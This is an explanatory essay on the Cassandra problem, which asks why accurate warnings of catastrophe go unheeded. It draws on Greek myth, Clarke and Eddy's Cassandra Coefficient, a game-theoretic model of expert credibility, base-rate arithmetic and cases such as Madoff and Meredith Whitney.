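# The Cassandra problem: accurate warnings of catastrophe that go unheeded

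## The myth, and how a true warning fails

The Cassandra problem is the question of why people fail to act on accurate warnings of catastrophe, and whether anyone can tell an accurate warning from a mistaken one before the catastrophe arrives. It is named after a Trojan princess in Greek myth who foretold the truth but whom nobody believed. Her name now appears in writing about terrorism, financial crashes, epidemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Here, a Cassandra is someone who accurately warns of a disaster but fails to get the people who could prevent it to act. It is hard to identify one in time, because usually only the disaster itself proves that the warning was accurate.

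People who call someone a Cassandra today usually mean that she worries too much, as Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy point out in *Warnings* (2017). The boy who cried wolf raised false alarms until the villagers ignored his one true alarm, and Chicken Little mistook a knock on the head for the sky falling. Cassandra never raised a false alarm, so her listeners had no such reason to doubt her.

### Cassandra and Laocoön

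In Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon*, first performed in 458 BC, Cassandra tells the story of the curse herself. Agamemnon, the Greek commander, has come home to Argos from the sack of Troy with Cassandra as his slave. He has gone into the palace, where his wife Clytemnestra means to kill him, while Cassandra stays outside and talks to the chorus, the old men of the city. She tells them that Apollo desired her and that she consented, then broke her word. She already had the gift of prophecy by then and was telling the Trojans what they would suffer. Apollo left her the gift but made it useless: "Ever since that fault I could persuade no one of anything."

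Despite the curse, the old men answer, "And yet to us at least the prophecies you utter seem true enough." They have good reason to say so, because Cassandra has just astonished them by accurately describing crimes from the family's past, which a foreigner had no ordinary way of knowing. They stop understanding her when she turns to the future. She drops the riddles and tells them they will see Agamemnon dead. They ask her to hush, and pray that it may not happen. Then they ask what man is behind the plot, although she has already told them that the killer is a woman. A little later they pity her for her own "death foretold", which they evidently accept, and they let her walk through the door to her death.

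Then Agamemnon cries out twice from inside, and the old men debate what to do. One wants to summon the townsfolk. Another wants to burst in while the sword is still wet. Someone objects that groans are poor evidence that a man is dead. They have just agreed to find out what has happened when Clytemnestra appears beside the two bodies.

Disbelief only partly explains why the warning fails. The old men believe Cassandra is a prophet and understand about half of her prophecy, but they do not act on it. She asks them to bear witness after her death, but never to stop the murder, and she says it makes no difference whether they believe her, because what is coming will come. A warner who thinks the disaster is inevitable gives her listeners little reason to act. Agamemnon, who most needed the warning, was indoors and did not hear it.

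In *The Cassandra Curse*, an episode of the psychology podcast Hidden Brain, Emily Wilson, a classicist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives some more ordinary reasons why Cassandra goes unheeded. Cassandra speaks in symbols and metaphors. She also has no authority, and people find it easy to dismiss even a clear statement of a frightening truth when it comes from someone they regard as an outsider. In Wilson's reading, Agamemnon wants to think of himself as a triumphant sacker of cities and takes in only what fits that image. These reasons seem right, but Cassandra's obscurity can explain only part of the failure, since her one plain sentence about Agamemnon's death was no more effective than her riddles.

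The more famous warning, about the wooden horse, is in Book II of Vergil's Latin epic, the *Aeneid*, where the Trojan survivor Aeneas tells the story. The Greeks have pretended to sail home and have left the horse outside Troy with soldiers in its belly. Thymoetes wants to drag it inside the walls. Capys wants to throw it into the sea, burn it, or bore into it. Then the priest Laocoön runs down from the citadel, shouting that the enemy has probably not gone and that Greek gifts come with tricks, especially where Ulysses is concerned. He says that either there are men inside, or the horse is an engine for getting over the walls or spying on the houses, or it hides some other trick. He hurls a spear into its side, and the hollow belly groans. Aeneas says that if the gods and the Trojans' own minds had not been against it, Laocoön would have persuaded them to hack the horse open, and Troy would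 still be standing.

Laocoön's warning fails because the Trojans believe a rival explanation. Shepherds bring in Sinon, a Greek who pretends to have escaped being sacrificed by his own side. He says the horse is an offering to the goddess Minerva, and that the Greeks made it too big for the gates because Troy will perish if the Trojans damage it but will one day carry the war to Greece if they take it in. The Trojans pity him and believe him. Two serpents then come out of the sea and kill Laocoön and his sons, and the crowd decides that he has been punished for throwing the spear. The Trojans breach their own wall to bring the horse in. It sticks at the threshold four times, and each time weapons clash inside it, but they keep pulling. Cassandra appears in only two lines, in which she foretells the end and, by the god's decree, no Trojan believes her.

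Unlike Cassandra, Laocoön was not cursed. He was a priest, and he had reasons and a piece of physical evidence, but the Trojans believed Sinon, who had a better story. Sinon explained why the horse was there and why it was so large, and he assured the Trojans that what many of them already wanted to do was also safe. Capys had proposed an easy test that would have settled the matter, but nobody carried it out.

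### Hear, believe, act

Clarke and Eddy, who both served on the White House National Security Council staff, became interested in the subject through official inquiries, which repeatedly found that an expert had predicted the disaster and that decision makers had ignored the prediction or made only a token response. They call such an episode a Cassandra Event. Their cases include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the financial crisis of 2008. They use these cases to derive the Cassandra Coefficient, a score for how likely a living warner is to be both right and ignored. They do not think that everyone who predicts doom deserves attention. Most such predictions come from cranks, they write, and some of the warnings that people heed turn out to be false, which also does harm.

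Clarke and Eddy say that a warning prevents a disaster only if somebody with the power to respond hears it, believes it and then acts on it. Each step is hard, and a warning with a 70 per cent chance of passing each one would pass all three only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). They argue that the odds are worse when the prediction departs from past experience or from what people already believe about the future. If acting also costs a lot of money, they put the chance of action close to zero.

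The stages are useful because different failures call for different remedies. Agamemnon, behind his palace door, needed someone to bring him the warning. The Trojans on the beach had heard Laocoön but needed a reason to believe him over Sinon. The old men of Argos needed a plan. Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings at King's College London, describes a modern case of the last kind on Hidden Brain, taken from Samantha Power's book on genocide. An official told a person who had brought him a warning that he could do nothing unless his telephones were ringing. Meyer suggests that the official may well have believed every word but lacked the public pressure he needed to act, in which case more evidence would not have helped.

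In practice, failing to believe a warning is hard to separate from failing to act on it. Clarke and Eddy describe decision makers who never dispute the evidence but do not behave as if they thought it true. To an observer, they look the same as people who are convinced but unable to act.

Their introduction includes Clarke's own account of the warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he was the White House's senior counter-terrorism official. Clarke does not claim to have been the Cassandra. He writes that many people were warning about al-Qaeda by 1999, including the FBI agent John O'Neill, the CIA's director George Tenet and most of the leaders of the CIA's Counter-Terrorism Center. They had strategic warning, the military term for knowing an enemy's intent, but lacked tactical warning, which means knowing the time, place and method. Laocoön was in much the same position,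 as he was sure that the Greeks meant harm but had to guess how.

A strategic warning can justify general precautions, but it does not identify which aeroplane to search. It is also easier to get right, because many different attacks would have confirmed it. Clarke blames the lack of a tactical warning on senior CIA staff, who he alleges deliberately kept the FBI and the White House from learning that the hijackers were already in the country. He himself calls the matter controversial.

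Clarke concludes that Bush administration officials heard the strategic warning but did not fully believe it and did not act on it. Most of them had been out of government for eight years, and their picture of the world was out of date. They found it hard to accept that the main threat to the United States was a group without a state, and even harder to accept that it would attack from inside the country, because that had never happened. Clarke is not neutral about these officials, since his own warnings were among those that went unheeded. His account does fit the general pattern in *Warnings*, in which officials struggle most with events that have no precedent.

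### Why rational listeners may ignore an honest expert

Listeners may also have good reason to ignore a well-meaning expert, and need not be superstitious, vain or out of date like those described so far. The economist Philippe Colo first circulated this argument as *Cassandra's Curse* (2021). The current version, *Communication Failure* (2026), written with Guillaume Pommey, uses climate change as its main example.

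The model has one expert and *n* listeners. Each listener chooses how much to engage in an activity that benefits him but adds to damage everyone shares, as a country does when it burns fuel. Only the expert knows how severe the damage is. The listeners know how likely each possible severity is. Before they choose, she sends them all a single public message that she loses nothing by sending and they can't check. Game theorists call this cheap talk. The expert wants the best total outcome, so she counts everyone's losses, while each listener counts only his own.

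The expert and her listeners are neither stupid nor prejudiced, and they all know one another's aims. Even listeners who knew the exact damage would do more of the harmful thing than the expert would like, because each ignores the harm he does to the others, which she counts. She cannot give them orders, but she could exaggerate the danger to frighten them into restraint, and they know it.

A simple version of the model, with quadratic costs and benefits, lets one put numbers on this. Let *e* be a listener's level of activity and let *k* measure how badly the shared damage hurts each person. The listener's payoff is

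*e* − *e*²/2 − (*k*/2) × (everyone's activity added together)²

A little more activity brings a listener a benefit of 1 − *e* and harms him by *k* times the total. When all *n* listeners choose the same level, the total is *ne*, so each stops where 1 − *e* = *kne*, which gives *e* = 1/(1 + *kn*). The expert counts the damage to all *n* listeners, so she wants them to stop where 1 − *e* = *kn*²*e*, which gives *e* = 1/(1 + *kn*²). They would choose the level she wants if they believed the damage to be *n* times worse than it is.

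Now take ten listeners, and suppose everyone knows that *k* lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05.

| True value of *k* | Activity if listeners know *k* | Activity the expert wants | Belief about *k* that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Both beliefs in the last column lie beyond 0.05, the worst that anyone thinks possible. So whatever the expert knows, she does best when her listeners believe something as close to 0.05 as possible, and if they trusted her, she would always announce 0.05. Because she would send the same message in every case, it carries no information, and the listeners ignore it and rely on what they already believed. If their average guess was 0.03, each chooses an activity level of 0.77.

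Suppose the true value is 0.05 and the expert says so. If the listeners ignore her, they each get a payoff of about −1.01. If they believe her, they each get −0.67, and if they all hold back as much as she wants, they each get +0.08. Disbelief lowers their payoff, but the larger loss comes at the third of Clarke and Eddy's stages, because people who fully believe the warning still leave most of the restraint to others.

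But when the true value is only 0.01, a successful lie would raise each listener's payoff from 0.08 to 0.22. The expert would exaggerate only to help her listeners, so knowing that she means well does not reassure them.

Colo and Pommey name three conditions that make communication fail: many contributors, a low impact of the damage on each individual, and limited uncertainty about how bad the damage is. Under mild technical assumptions, they prove that no message can inform anyone when the damage listeners expect beforehand is at most *n* times the lowest possible damage. A larger *n* or a lower expected damage makes this inequality easier to satisfy. Multiplying every possible damage by ten doesn't affect it, so "low" has to mean low relative to the mildest case, not in absolute terms. Communication can also fail when the inequality doesn't hold.

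Counterintuitively, the condition about uncertainty means that an expert can be more credible when the range of possibilities is wider, as extending the range in the example shows. If *k* can be as low as 0.001, an expert who knows it is that low would want her ten listeners to believe 0.01. Convincing them of 0.05 would scare them into giving up more than was good for them. She would rather tell the truth, so they can believe her when she says the damage is very mild. That message is of limited use because, if every value in the range is equally likely, it is credible only up to a *k* of about 0.0012, and she has to give the same alarm for everything above that. This agrees with another of Colo and Pommey's results, that as the number of listeners grows, any remaining communication becomes less precise about the severe cases, which are the ones a Cassandra would be warning about.

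Colo and Pommey believe that real climate experts tell the truth, but they argue that this does not help while listeners cannot distinguish truthfulness from well-meant exaggeration. Even an expert who cares about accuracy cannot credibly reveal everything she knows if she also gives any weight to welfare. An expert who sides with the people most exposed to the damage does somewhat better, because her aims are closer to those of the listeners whose behaviour matters most to her.

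Two predictions distinguish this account from explanations based on bias or inattention. The first is that trust in an expert should fall as the number of contributors rises, even among people who share her politics. Colo and Pommey propose testing this by comparing trust in experts on global climate policy with trust in experts on local pollution, but they do not carry out the test. The second is that trust should depend more on whether listeners think the expert's interests match theirs than on whether they think she is competent. Here they cite experiments by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, in which perceived common interests and perceived expertise both predicted a speaker's credibility, and party loyalty did not improve the prediction. These results support the claim that interests matter, but they indicate that perceived competence matters too.

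The model stops applying once listeners can check the evidence for themselves. Colo and Pommey think it fits the late 1980s and early 1990s best, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate in 1988. The public could not yet see warming, and the case for it rested on computer models and ancient ice. Reputation, several experts speaking independently, and photographs can each restore some credibility. In 2003 Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's foreign aid agency, warned the Bush administration about the killing in Darfur, in western Sudan, and had spy satellites photograph the burning villages day by day. He had another advantage because he had campaigned for the president and the president's father. The administration sent aid and put pressure on the Sudanese government. Hundreds of thousands of people still died, but Meyer told Hidden Brain that he thinks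 the toll would otherwise have been worse.

The model also does not cover listeners who do not add to the danger. The expert gains by exaggerating only because each listener's activity hurts the others. A forecaster who tells a family that a hurricane will hit their house wants what the family wants, and so has no such motive to overstate the wind. The Trojans had not built the horse, and the officials who read about al-Qaeda in 2001 were not contributing to the plot. If those listeners were wrong to disbelieve, the commons problem neither excuses nor explains their mistake. The explanation would be Sinon's lie for the Trojans and, if Clarke is right, a ten-year-old picture of the world for the officials.

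## Clarke and Eddy's test for a credible warner

Clarke and Eddy designed the Cassandra Coefficient for listeners who cannot check a warning themselves but can study the person who brings it and how others react to it. Clarke worked for the US government from 1973 to 2003. Eddy left government for business and became head of Ergo, an intelligence firm for companies.

Clarke and Eddy studied seven disasters that someone had predicted, identified recurring traits in the warners, the audiences and the dangers, and made them into a checklist. They then applied it to seven warnings that were still unresolved in 2017, about artificial intelligence, pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, asteroids, gene editing and internet-connected devices. In the book they decline to endorse any of these predictions and leave the verdict to the reader, but in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke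 describes the experts who made them as "very likely to be right".

### The seven past cases

In the summer of 1990 Charles Allen, the US intelligence officer responsible for warning, sent the White House a formal warning of war over Kuwait. He had never issued one before in his long career, and the White House ignored him. Ivor van Heerden, of Louisiana State University's Hurricane Center, modelled storm surges and concluded that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. The seismologist Yukinobu Okamura warned about the danger to the Fukushima nuclear plant. Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, foresaw the rise of ISIS, and the stock analyst Meredith Whitney saw that Citigroup was in trouble before the crash of 2008. Clarke and Eddy also discuss mining disasters in West Virginia, which a federal agency existed to prevent.

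The remaining case is Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, which uses later investors' money to pay earlier investors their supposed profits. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and protect them with options, contracts that limit the loss if prices fall. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst in Boston, worked out that this strategy could not produce the steady gains Madoff reported, and that too few of these options existed for a fund of that size.

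Markopolos took detailed complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2000 and 2001, and its staff dismissed them. In 2005 he told the SEC it was "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The staff never properly analysed that claim either, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*. Madoff confessed in December 2008, and a court sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

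The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then wrote a 450-page report on how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. ABC News reported that he counted five probes of Madoff and six substantive complaints. (Clarke says that Markopolos went to the SEC six times, but he may be confusing those visits with Kotz's count of complaints.) Two SEC teams were investigating Madoff without knowing about each other until Madoff told them. Supervisors discouraged investigators from looking beyond front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders. Madoff also sat in on interviews with his staff. When one employee left an interview in a hurry at three in the afternoon, Madoff said that her lunch had arrived.

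### Twenty-four criteria under four headings

Clarke and Eddy sort their 24 criteria under the warning, the decision makers, the warner and the critics.

Six criteria concern the warning. *Response availability* means that somebody could prevent or soften the disaster. *Initial occurrence syndrome* is the assumption that what has never happened never will. In a Big Think video, Clarke says that officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating about ISIS because nothing of the kind had happened before. *Erroneous consensus* means that most experts wrongly agree that there is no danger. *Magnitude overload* means that the predicted harm is too large to take in, and *outlandishness* means that it sounds like fiction. People giggle when Clarke asks them about an asteroid destroying a city, partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow up an asteroid in a film. The *invisible obvious* is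 a danger in plain view that people fail to notice.

Response availability can be hard to judge. Ford wanted the United States to arm the Free Syrian Army, and Clarke and Eddy argue that this would have stopped ISIS from taking over the Syrian opposition. Joshua Sinai, a security analyst who reviewed their book for the Washington Times, thinks the situation was much more complicated because that army included substantial elements of the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood. Ford may have been right about the danger but proposed a response that would not have worked.

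Seven criteria concern the decision makers. *Diffusion of responsibility* means that nobody clearly has the job of responding. Clarke's example, in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, is a data scientist who repeatedly told the credit agency Equifax that hackers could get in, while several people shared responsibility for acting. *Agenda inertia* is the reluctance of leaders, such as presidents and chief executives, to divert money and attention from their own plans when a stranger asks them to. *Ideological response rejection* occurs when the remedy offends the listener's politics, as a new tax or regulation might. *Profiles in cowardice*, a play on the title of John F. Kennedy's book, covers leaders who lack the nerve to act. *Satisficing*, in Clarke and Eddy's usage, means responding in a way that leaves the problem unsolved, such as ordering another study. *Inability to discern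 the unusual* is a failure to notice that one warning differs from the routine ones. The White House's treatment of Allen seems a good example.

The last criterion in this group is *complexity mismatch*, in which decision makers cannot follow a warning and dislike depending on someone whose skills they cannot judge. Clarke cites Markopolos, who brought formulas and charts to a room of lawyers. Kotz's findings partly support Clarke. One examination team consisted entirely of lawyers with experience mostly in litigation, not trading, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, and Madoff told examiners that he timed the market by "gut feel".

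But the SEC didn't need the mathematics to catch Madoff. *SEC Inspector General Finds Madoff Enforcement Failures* (Hamilton, 2009) reports that Kotz, the inspector general, thought perhaps the worst failure of the enforcement investigation was that nobody checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party. A lawyer could have done that easily, just as the Trojans could have bored into the horse.

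### The warner and the critics

Clarke told Big Think that the warner is probably "the most important determinant" in the scheme. He describes the warner as an internationally recognised expert who has typically never predicted a disaster before. She usually runs the programme that collects the data, and she sees a pattern in it that her colleagues have missed. She is so sure of her analysis that she feels obliged to act on it. When people ignore, ridicule or fire her, she becomes more strident, which puts them off further.

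The seven criteria for the warner follow this portrait closely: *proven technical expert*, *data driven*, *orthogonal thinker* (someone who comes at a problem from an unusual angle), *questioner*, *sense of personal responsibility*, *high anxiety* and *off-putting personality*. The anxiety criterion comes from a theory, which Clarke credits to an Israeli psychiatrist, that some anxious but highly capable people have "sentinel intelligence". They are the first in the theatre to smell smoke, and they pull the alarm. On the last trait, Joel Brenner, a former head of US counter-intelligence, said that many of these people "have a special talent for burning bridges" when he spoke with Clarke at the event that MIT News covered.

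Clarke adds that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. This sign is more useful because anyone can look for it before the disaster. Sharing the data is also a risk for the warner, because a colleague might find a mistake.

The absence of earlier predictions is a more doubtful sign of credibility. It screens out people who announce a new catastrophe every year, but it also counts against James Hansen, one of the book's seven living warners. Hansen warned Congress about global warming in 1988, and The Penn Gazette article presents his forecast about the sea as a new prediction three decades later. A warner whose earlier alarm came true surely deserves more trust than a beginner, so the test should count false alarms against her, not earlier predictions in general.

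The four criteria for critics are *scientific reticence*, *personal or professional investment*, *non-expert rejection* and the *"now is not the time" fallacy*. The investment may be financial; tobacco companies, for example, paid experts to deny that smoking was a problem. Non-expert rejection means that people without the relevant knowledge dismiss the warning. The fallacy is putting off a response to wait for a better moment that does not come.

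Scientific reticence is a reluctance to draw conclusions until the data are complete. Clarke illustrates it with Hansen, who thinks the sea will rise much faster than the UN's climate panel expects. Hansen points to the Eemian, a period that ended about 115,000 years ago, when the planet was only about one degree Celsius warmer than today but the sea stood five to nine metres higher. He thinks a rise of that size could come within 50 years. Other experts told Clarke that Hansen was making leaps of faith, though none said his data were wrong. Hansen replied that he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly to satisfy them, according to the account on Big Think.

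Clarke counts the critics' silence about the data in Hansen's favour. But a leap of faith is a flaw in reasoning from data to conclusion, so good data do not fix it. Before the event, misplaced reticence and sound scientific caution look the same. Even sympathetic readers disagree about who shows this reticence. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review in the national security journal PRISM, attributes it to the warner, who has rushed ahead without complete data, whereas Clarke attributes it to the warner's critics.

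### Scoring Madoff

The user considers the criteria under each heading, then rates the heading as a whole high, moderate, low or absent. The result is four ratings, not a mathematical coefficient as the name suggests. Garber notes that the method relies on an analyst's subjective judgement and that Clarke and Eddy do not propose a formula. A Goodreads reviewer admired the definitions but complained that the chapters on current warnings hardly explain how the scores were reached.

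Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, applied the test to Markopolos's warnings in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. The table lists his verdicts under Clarke and Eddy's headings.

| Heading | Fits the Madoff case | Clearly does not fit | Unclear, probably does not fit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability | Initial occurrence syndrome; erroneous consensus | Magnitude overload; outlandishness; invisible obvious | Low |
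| Decision makers | Complexity mismatch (doubtful); profiles in cowardice; satisficing | Diffusion of responsibility; agenda inertia | Inability to discern the unusual; ideological response rejection | Moderate |
| The warner | Technical expert; off-putting personality; data driven; questioner; sense of personal responsibility | Orthogonal thinker | High anxiety | High |
| The critics | Non-expert rejection | Scientific reticence; personal or professional investment; "now is not the time" fallacy | None | Low |

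Ten of the 24 criteria fit the Madoff case, and five of those describe Markopolos himself. McCluskey concluded that the test would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff a somewhat low priority, although they were true.

Some of his verdicts are open to dispute. For example, he marks diffusion of responsibility as clearly absent, although two SEC teams were investigating Madoff without knowing about each other. He expects Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of his choices and says they should not be surprised when their advice produces disagreement. He also asks, reasonably, how he could find out how anxious a stranger is.

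The low rating for the warning is more troubling because it does not depend on a borderline judgment. Ponzi schemes had happened many times before, so there was no initial occurrence syndrome. Many people in finance already distrusted Madoff, so there was no erroneous consensus. Both facts lowered Markopolos's score even though they made him easier to believe.

Clarke's remark about the most important determinant suggests a reply. McCluskey rated the warner high, and if that heading matters most, Markopolos deserved a hearing however the other three were rated. The test would then give the right result in the Madoff case, but users would need to know when one heading can outweigh the other three.

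McCluskey then tried the criteria on other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the shortage of internet addresses and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (an old joke, since the chemical is water). He answered "maybe" to each.

### Being right and being ignored

The Madoff score is a problem because Clarke and Eddy want a single score to cover both whether a warning is right and whether it is ignored. Readers have taken it to measure only one or the other. One reviewer took it to measure the risk that decision makers will ignore a warning, while an article on IBM's security site treated it as a measure of how likely the predicted event is.

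Two warners can be equally likely to be both right and ignored even when one is much more likely to be right. The chance that a warner is both right and ignored is the chance that she is right multiplied by the chance that people ignore her if she is. Suppose these chances are 60 and 20 per cent for one warner, and 15 and 80 per cent for another. Both come to 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12). A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a city needs to know how likely the warner is to be right, which the combined figure doesn't show.

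Few of the 24 criteria, chiefly expertise and data, bear directly on whether the warner is right, though a questioning habit of mind probably helps. Most of the others predict that the warning will be ignored, and some of these are, if anything, evidence against it. Outlandish claims are usually false, as are claims that nearly all the experts in a field reject. The "erroneous consensus" criterion also assumes that the warner is right, since an observer can't know before the disaster that the consensus is wrong.

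A false warning can therefore score high. A Goodreads reviewer of Clarke and Eddy's book wrote that she might be a Cassandra herself. She believes that radiation from smart electricity meters disabled her and will wreak havoc on humanity, and she says she has no degree, data or peer-reviewed papers. Her warning describes an unprecedented harm on an enormous scale, the experts disagree with her, no single official could respond, and she feels a strong duty to speak. She could plausibly score high for the warning, the decision makers and the critics, and low only as a warner. That would put her ahead of Markopolos, who got one high, one moderate and two lows by McCluskey's reckoning.

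Clarke would not accept her as a credible warner. He told the MIT audience that a warner cannot be "any old person off the street", according to MIT News, but has to be an acknowledged expert who has studied the data. The test becomes much more sensible if every warner must meet these two conditions before anyone considers the rest, because most cranks would fail them. The signs of neglect can then show where a credible expert is likely to go unheard. They still cannot settle a dispute between two credible experts, and a warning that most of a field rejects usually involves such a dispute.

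For those cases, Clarke proposes that decision makers take on the burden of proof. In remarks that IBM quotes, he says they must try to disprove a serious warning and, if they fail, keep watching the danger. This advice costs little to follow as long as it requires only watching. But nobody can disprove most predictions about the distant future, and the rule doesn't help decision makers choose which of them justify substantial spending.

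### The National Warning Office and the Cassandra award

According to The Penn Gazette article, Clarke and Eddy want a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President, with a deliberately vague mandate to look across all departments for new threats. It would leave out continuing problems such as obesity and concentrate on possible disasters that no part of the government is dealing with. It would also encourage agencies to tolerate dissent from qualified experts, and train a small group of people from every cabinet department to recognise warnings. Clarke and Eddy would keep this team small and outside the intelligence community, though it could ask intelligence agencies to collect information.

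A score that combines accuracy with neglect could be useful to an office like this. The office would look for warnings that are both plausible and unattended, and it could leave a well-founded warning alone if another agency was already handling it. For each warning it found, it could choose among four responses: surveillance, hedging (cheap preparations in case the warner is right), mitigation and prevention.

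Garber doubts that detecting threats is the main problem. He writes that NASA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies already employ people who understand the threats in the book, but that they are badly short of resources. He also finds no guidance on how to rank an asteroid or a pandemic against Russia or North Korea, a surprising omission by two former members of the National Security Council staff. McCluskey thinks the office is cheap enough to be worth trying but sees little reason to hope it would make much difference. By 2025 no president had created the office.

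In May 2017, while promoting their book, Clarke and Eddy announced a non-profit foundation and an Annual Cassandra Award. They had the support of the former CIA director Michael Hayden and two of the warners featured in the book, Meredith Whitney and the journalist Laurie Garrett. They asked the public to nominate credible people whose warnings of catastrophe were being ignored, and planned to announce a winner every year.

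## False alarms, hindsight and self-styled Cassandras

Clarke and Eddy began with disasters and looked back for an expert who had foreseen each one. This is a good way to find Cassandras, but it cannot show how they differ from people who raise false alarms, because the sample leaves those people out.

Suppose that all seven warners in the past cases were data-driven experts who felt a duty to speak. To learn whether those traits predict accuracy, one would also have to check how common they are among people who warned of disasters that never came. If they are just as common in that group, they don't help identify accurate warnings.

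Peter McCluskey, the investor who scored the Madoff warnings, raises a similar objection to the case of Meredith Whitney and Citigroup. He writes in Bayesian Investor that thousands of people with similar competence try to attract attention or move markets by warning that something is wrong with a particular company. He ignores most of them because their prescient warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. With so many people making predictions, a few will be right about a giant bank by luck. A reader of Clarke's article in The Penn Gazette made the same point, commenting that he could start a blog for every major city, forecast a severe downturn in each, and be right about a few of them without being a genius.

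The sample also leaves out accurate warners who succeeded. McCluskey notes that many people in Japan thought the country's tsunami precautions were inadequate because they did not account for evidence from a tsunami in 869. At least one of these people persuaded those responsible for a nuclear site to protect it properly. The only difference McCluskey could find in the book between this person and the warners who were ignored was that this person sounded more confident, or perhaps louder. Comparing the two can help explain why people listen to a warning, but it cannot help anyone judge whether a warning is right, since all of these warners were right.

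### What an 8 per cent chance is worth

If true warnings are rare, most of the warnings that pass even a good test will be false. Nobody knows the base rate for warnings of catastrophe (the share that turn out to be true), so the numbers here are invented. If 20 of 1,000 warnings are true, a test that passes 90 per cent of the true warnings and 20 per cent of the false ones will pass 18 true warnings and 196 false ones.

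| | True warnings | False warnings | All warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Fail the test | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A warning that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being true (18 ÷ 214). That is four times the base rate, so the test is useful, but more than nine in ten of the warnings it passes are still false. Passing every true warning would raise the figure only to about 9 per cent (20 ÷ 216), whereas passing 5 per cent of the false ones instead of 20 per cent would raise it to about 27 per cent (18 ÷ 67). Improving such a test therefore requires studying false warnings, and Clarke and Eddy's seven past cases do not include any.

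An 8 per cent chance can still justify action. A precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < chance of the disaster × loss the precaution would prevent

Suppose each disaster would do £50 million of damage, and a precaution costing £1 million would prevent all of it. Acting on all 1,000 warnings would cost £1,000 million and prevent £1,000 million of damage, for no overall gain. Acting only on the 214 that pass would cost £214 million and prevent £900 million. Most of those precautions would prove unnecessary, but the policy would still save £686 million overall. If each precaution cost £5 million, the same policy would lose money.

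One can apply this rule to a real false alarm, the American swine flu programme of 1976. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a study for the European Environment Agency, a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The previous pandemic, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent another loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent (135 ÷ 3,900).

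The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the Center for Disease Control suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then the Center had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Lawsuits helped push the total cost to roughly $225 million, which raises the break-even chance to about 6 per cent. Even with hindsight, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, which would have been cheaper. By some accounts, the Center's director and a few colleagues dismissed this idea during a break in the meeting because distributing the vaccine would take too long.

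### Whitney and Garrett outside the book

Whitney's 2007 prediction about Citigroup made her famous. In December 2010 she predicted on *60 Minutes* that American states and cities would default on 50 to 100 sizeable debts, worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". She said this would become a worry within the next 12 months. The record for such defaults in a single year was $8.2 billion, in 2008, according to Bloomberg News' *Meredith Whitney overreaching with muni bond meltdown call*.

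Investors pulled some $14 billion out of municipal bond funds in about six weeks. But Columbia Journalism Review reported that defaults fell by a quarter in 2011, to $2.1 billion. Municipal bonds returned 10.7 per cent that year, while large American shares returned 2.1 per cent. Whitney called her figure a "guesstimate". She later denied having given a precise estimate for a specific period, and InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes* compares that denial with her words in the broadcast.

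Her forecast would probably have scored well on Clarke and Eddy's test. She was a celebrated analyst, she had a very long report to support her forecast, and she predicted harm on an unprecedented scale. Her critics were brokers, analysts and fund managers who resented a newcomer to their market. Under the test, a critic's professional investment counts in the warner's favour, but these critics also understood municipal bonds and were right to reject her forecast.

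McDonald (2012) argues in *Meredith Whitney was right* that Whitney's only mistake was being too specific, since local finances were a mess and services were getting worse. Others say she was just early, because Detroit and Puerto Rico did default later. The columnist Brian Chappatta replies in InvestmentNews' *Meredith Whitney was wrong about munis* (2018) that being early is the same as being wrong, and that many investors had seen those two defaults coming. Chappatta's argument is stronger. The number and the date were the most useful parts of Whitney's forecast because they let everyone find out that it was wrong. McDonald replaces her forecast with a vaguer claim that almost nothing could have refuted.

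When *Warnings* presented Whitney as a Cassandra in 2017, it had long been on record that the defaults she predicted had not happened. She was still right about Citigroup, but the two forecasts together are a better guide to her judgement than the first alone.

A correct forecast of a rare event may even be a sign of poor judgement. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extremes. When an extreme event happens, they are therefore more likely than careful forecasters to have predicted it, but they will also have predicted many that never happened. Whitney's record fits this pattern, although two forecasts are far too few to establish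 it.

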